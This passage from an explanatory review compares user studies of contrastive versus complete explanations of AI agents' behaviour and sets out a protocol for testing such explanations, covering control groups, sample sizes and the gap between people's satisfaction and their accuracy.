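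Of the 87 people who took part, the researchers excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice. The results therefore apply to people who can already read a decision tree.

### How both results can hold

In the grid study, people chose between two agents that were both on the screen, so they didn't have to remember either one. In the maze study, they predicted one agent's actions while recalling the other agent.

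The question in the maze study also favours complete trees. A contrastive tree leaves out everything the two policies share, and a person predicting Bob's action needs that information half the time. If participants had been asked whether Bob and Alice would act differently in a given square, the contrastive tree would have given the answer at once, while users of the complete tree would have had to work out Alice's move and compare it with Bob's. Nobody has run that version of the study, and the closest evidence is the Frogger study, where disagreement clips worked better than separate highlight reels.

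This suggests matching the explanation to the reader's job. A manager choosing between two versions of a driving agent needs to see how they differ, with both versions in view. A safety driver who must predict what the new car will do next probably needs a complete description of it, unless that description is too long to use. Narayanan and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to become relatively more useful as complete ones get longer, but they tested nothing larger than ten leaves. A driver with years of experience of the old car may also find a contrastive explanation easier than someone who memorised Alice's rule minutes before, though few real policies can be written as a rule as short as hers.

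The exercise-advice experiment in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tested a foil that needs no memorising, the choice people would probably have made themselves. An AI system recommended exercises for fictional clients, and 628 people took part. One explanation compared Pilates with the resistance training that many people would have picked for a client who wanted flexibility as well as strength. When people later worked without help, those who had seen such contrasts answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 39% after one-sided explanations and 32% with no earlier AI help. People who had seen a randomly chosen foil answered 41% correctly, but the difference from 47% was not quite significant.

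Contrasts helped only with learning. While people still had the AI's advice, those who saw contrasts were right 56% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw one-sided explanations. Both groups followed the AI's wrong recommendations 58% of the time.

### Agents with written plans

A 2026 human study in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* adds a group that received no explanation. One of the other two groups received full explanations, and the other received contrastive ones. The paper, by Michael Winikoff, covers agents that follow written rules and plans, so the explanations are accurate by construction. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses.

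People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read the full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. The advantage of contrastive explanations in this study may therefore come from sparing people a long explanation.

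When asked which explanation they preferred, people chose the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In both scenarios where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one used the wrong foil. In one, the robot flips a pancake, and the contrastive explanation is that it has a spatula. This explains why it didn't toss the pancake in the air, but many readers probably wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment. The full explanation included the relevant fact, that the first side was ready. In the other, the drone flies to a charging station instead of guiding a rescuer. The contrastive explanation is that it was not yet at the station, which leaves out its low battery.

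These results are weaker evidence than the tree study's because participants only gave opinions and didn't have to predict anything or find a mistake. The systems also behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would raise trust in a faulty system just as much. Winikoff also removed 27 people because their short and long trust ratings disagreed. Excluding people based on the outcome being measured can distort the result.

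### A test protocol

To test whether its contrastive display helps people choose between versions of the highway car, a team first needs a question with a right answer, such as which of two versions will crash less often. The team can find the answer in advance by running each version for thousands of drives. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a similar task, in which people had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed.

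The test question should match what readers will do with the explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several options. Predicting an agent's next action is easy to score, but people can sometimes guess the action, and the task reveals little about plans that take hundreds of steps. Identifying the agent's goal covers the longer term but requires several agents trained on different rewards.

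A control group should get the same information without the contrast. For the highway car, this group could get separate descriptions of both versions, based on the same situations and about as long as the contrastive display. Without such a group, the team can't tell whether people score well because of the contrast or because the question is easy. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people had to work out a Pac-Man agent's action from a decision tree, but they all saw the same tree. Another group could see contrasts with a random foil, as in the exercise study, to test whether the choice of foil matters.

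The newer version should be worse in about half the pairs. If 65% of updates help, as in the grid study's control group, a person who accepts every update will score 65% without understanding anything. With an even split, that person will score 50%. The team should also report results separately for better and worse versions, since an overall average may not reveal that a group accepts or rejects nearly everything. The test needs several pairs of policies, because a display may work for one kind of difference but not another. At least some questions should be about situations the display didn't show.

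The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as 42.0% against 72.7%, it needs about 37 independent answers per group. For a gap of 50% against 60%, it needs about 385. Extra answers from the same person add less information than answers from new people. The team should set its rules for excluding participants before it sees any results, and report how many people each rule removed.

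The study should measure satisfaction, confidence and preference as separate outcomes. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Pac-Man agent was pursuing. People were right 53.0% of the time when they saw videos of similar moments from the agent's training, and 28.7% of the time when they read a description of its next action. Chance was 25%. Yet they rated their understanding almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. When they were very confident in an answer based on the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

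The same gap between how much people like an explanation and how well they perform with it has appeared throughout this field. Examples include the popularity of SySLLM's summaries and the Diplomacy hypotheses that experts liked but test-takers couldn't use. In the COViz study, the group that saw only driving clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, and had the lowest accuracy.

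Opinions can still capture what a score misses. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators give each robot policy's attempt a success score and also say which policy they prefer. In one case both policies completed the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that succeeded on its first try. Ratings can also reveal an explanation's drawbacks. Participants in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), who supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system, liked having an alternative manoeuvre for comparison but reported a higher workload. The team should collect such ratings before telling people whether their answers were right, as Narayanan and colleagues did, so that knowing how well they did doesn't influence their ratings.
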